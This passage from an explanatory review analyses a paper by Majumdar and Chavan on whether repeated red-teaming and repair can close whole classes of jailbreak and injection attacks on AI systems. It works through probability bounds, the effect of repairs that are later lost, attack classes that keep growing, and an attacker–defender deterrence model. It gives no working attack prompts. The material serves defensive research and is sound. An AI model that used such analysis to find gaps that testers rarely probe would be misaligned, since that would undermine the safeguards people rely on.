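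Majumdar and Chavan suggest treating the stored cases as a contract that every new input filter has to satisfy by blocking all the stored attacks and letting through all the stored harmless prompts. Their prototype checks such contracts in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A successful check gives certainty about the stored prompts, but covering a whole family of attacks would take a precise description of the family and a separate proof.

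### How long testing and repair would take

Majumdar and Chavan also worked out when repeated testing and repair would close an entire attack class. Their main theorem concerns a fixed class of N attacks and makes three assumptions:

- In every round of testing, each attack that still works has a chance of at least ε of being discovered, whatever has happened before.
- Developers successfully repair every attack they discover before the next round.
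- No later update undoes a repair.

The probability that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most

$$N(1-\varepsilon)^t$$

A given attack survives each round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^t. The chance that at least one of N attacks survives is at most the sum of their separate chances, which proves the formula.

With N = 1 million and ε = 0.001, the bound falls to 1% after about 18,400 rounds. That takes just over two years at one round an hour, or about 50 years at one round a day. The number of attacks has little effect by itself, since a thousand times as many would add only about 6,900 rounds if ε stayed the same.

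But ε can't stay the same if each repair fixes only one attack. Suppose testers report at most k attacks per round. When all N attacks still work, their chances of discovery add up to at most k, so the attack least likely to be found has at most a k/N chance. For a million attacks and ε = 0.001, testers would have to find at least 1,000 different attacks in every early round. With one report per round, ε is at most one in a million, and the bound requires about 18 million rounds.

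Repairs have to cover families of attacks. In an example from Majumdar and Chavan, testers try one randomly chosen attack per round. If each repair stops only the attack tested, stopping all of a million attacks takes about 14.4 million rounds on average. If the attacks form 1,000 equal families and each repair stops a whole family, the average is about 7,500 rounds. A family that testers seldom encounter can still take a long time to stop, even if it is large. Repairs that sometimes fail only slow the process, as long as the failed attempts don't undo earlier repairs.

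Repairs to ordinary software often don't block the whole family of attacks either. In *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026), AI agents patched known vulnerabilities and then attacked the patched programs. In 41% of the 99 cases that reached this second stage, an agent got past a patch that had blocked the original attack, though some of these bypasses may be minor variants.

The assumption about discovery also fails if there is even one attack that no tester would ever try, because that attack has no chance of being found and so is never fixed. Majumdar and Chavan show that the chance of discovery can shrink over time and the attack will still eventually be found, provided that the chances for all rounds add up to infinity. A chance of 1/t in round t is enough, but with a chance of 1/t² from the second round on, there is a 50% probability that nobody ever finds the attack. Combining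 automated tests, human attackers and reports of real incidents helps to catch attacks that one method would miss, but an incident report arrives only after someone has suffered harm. Discovery may also take most of the compute, as it did in Go, where finding the attacks took about 18 times as much compute as training against them.

The assumption that repairs last is the one that evidence from real networks most clearly contradicts. Angioni and colleagues' image networks lost protection on 2% to 6% of images in one update. Even rare losses can keep many attacks working. Suppose that each working attack has a 0.001 chance of being repaired in each round, and each repaired attack has a 0.0001 chance of working again. Repairs and losses balance when about 9% of the attacks work, or 91,000 out of a million, and further testing does not lower that share. To keep the average below one working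 attack in a million, the chance of losing a repair would have to be less than about one in a billion per round. Majumdar and Chavan recognize that fine-tuning can disrupt safety training, but they leave the case where repairs are lost to future work.

### When new attacks keep appearing

An attack class can also grow. A model that accepts longer conversations is open to attacks that didn't fit into shorter ones, and an agent with a new tool can do new kinds of damage. Majumdar and Chavan prove that, under similar assumptions, developers eventually repair every particular attack, even if the class grows without limit. But there may never be a time when all attacks are repaired. For example, if developers repair an endless list of attacks in order, one per round, they eventually reach each attack, but some attack still works after every round. This is compatible with Vassilev's claim that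 every fixed set of guardrails misses something.

For a user, the number of attacks that work today matters more than whether each will fail someday. If ten new attacks appear every round and testers have a 0.001 chance of finding each one in a given round, about 10,000 attacks will still work at any time in the long run.

### What it takes to deter an attacker

A defender who can't close every attack may still make attacking unprofitable. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race to find one vulnerability. The defender first chooses how much to spend on finding vulnerabilities (at a rate m) and on repairing the system after a break-in (at a rate μ). The attacker sees these choices and decides how hard to search. Each unit of search effort costs the attacker c and finds vulnerabilities at a rate r, and a successful attack earns v per unit of time until the repair. Attacking doesn't pay if

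$$m\mu \geq \frac{vr}{c}$$

In their illustrative example, m, μ, r and c are all 1 and v is 4. The attacker then wins the race half the time. Doubling both of the defender's rates would deter the attacker completely, and so would quadrupling either one. If the product falls short of the threshold, the chance of a break-in is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{m\mu c}{vr}}$$

The model also supports investing in fast repair even when break-ins continue. With the attacker's cost reduced to 0.25, Majumdar and Chavan compared a defender who could invest only in discovery with one who could also invest in faster repair. At their best spending levels, both suffered a break-in 58% of the time, but the expected time under attack was 0.58 units for the first defender and 0.25 for the second. Deterring all attacks can cost more than the losses it prevents, in which case the defender does better to accept some break-ins.

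None of these numbers comes from real attacks, but the threshold implies that if automation halves the attacker's cost, the defender must double the product of the discovery and repair rates to deter the same attack. The model also assumes that the attacker profits steadily until the repair. That assumption may fit someone who sells access to a jailbroken chatbot, and it supports the rapid patching that OpenAI uses for its browser. It doesn't fit a thief who empties an account in the first minute.
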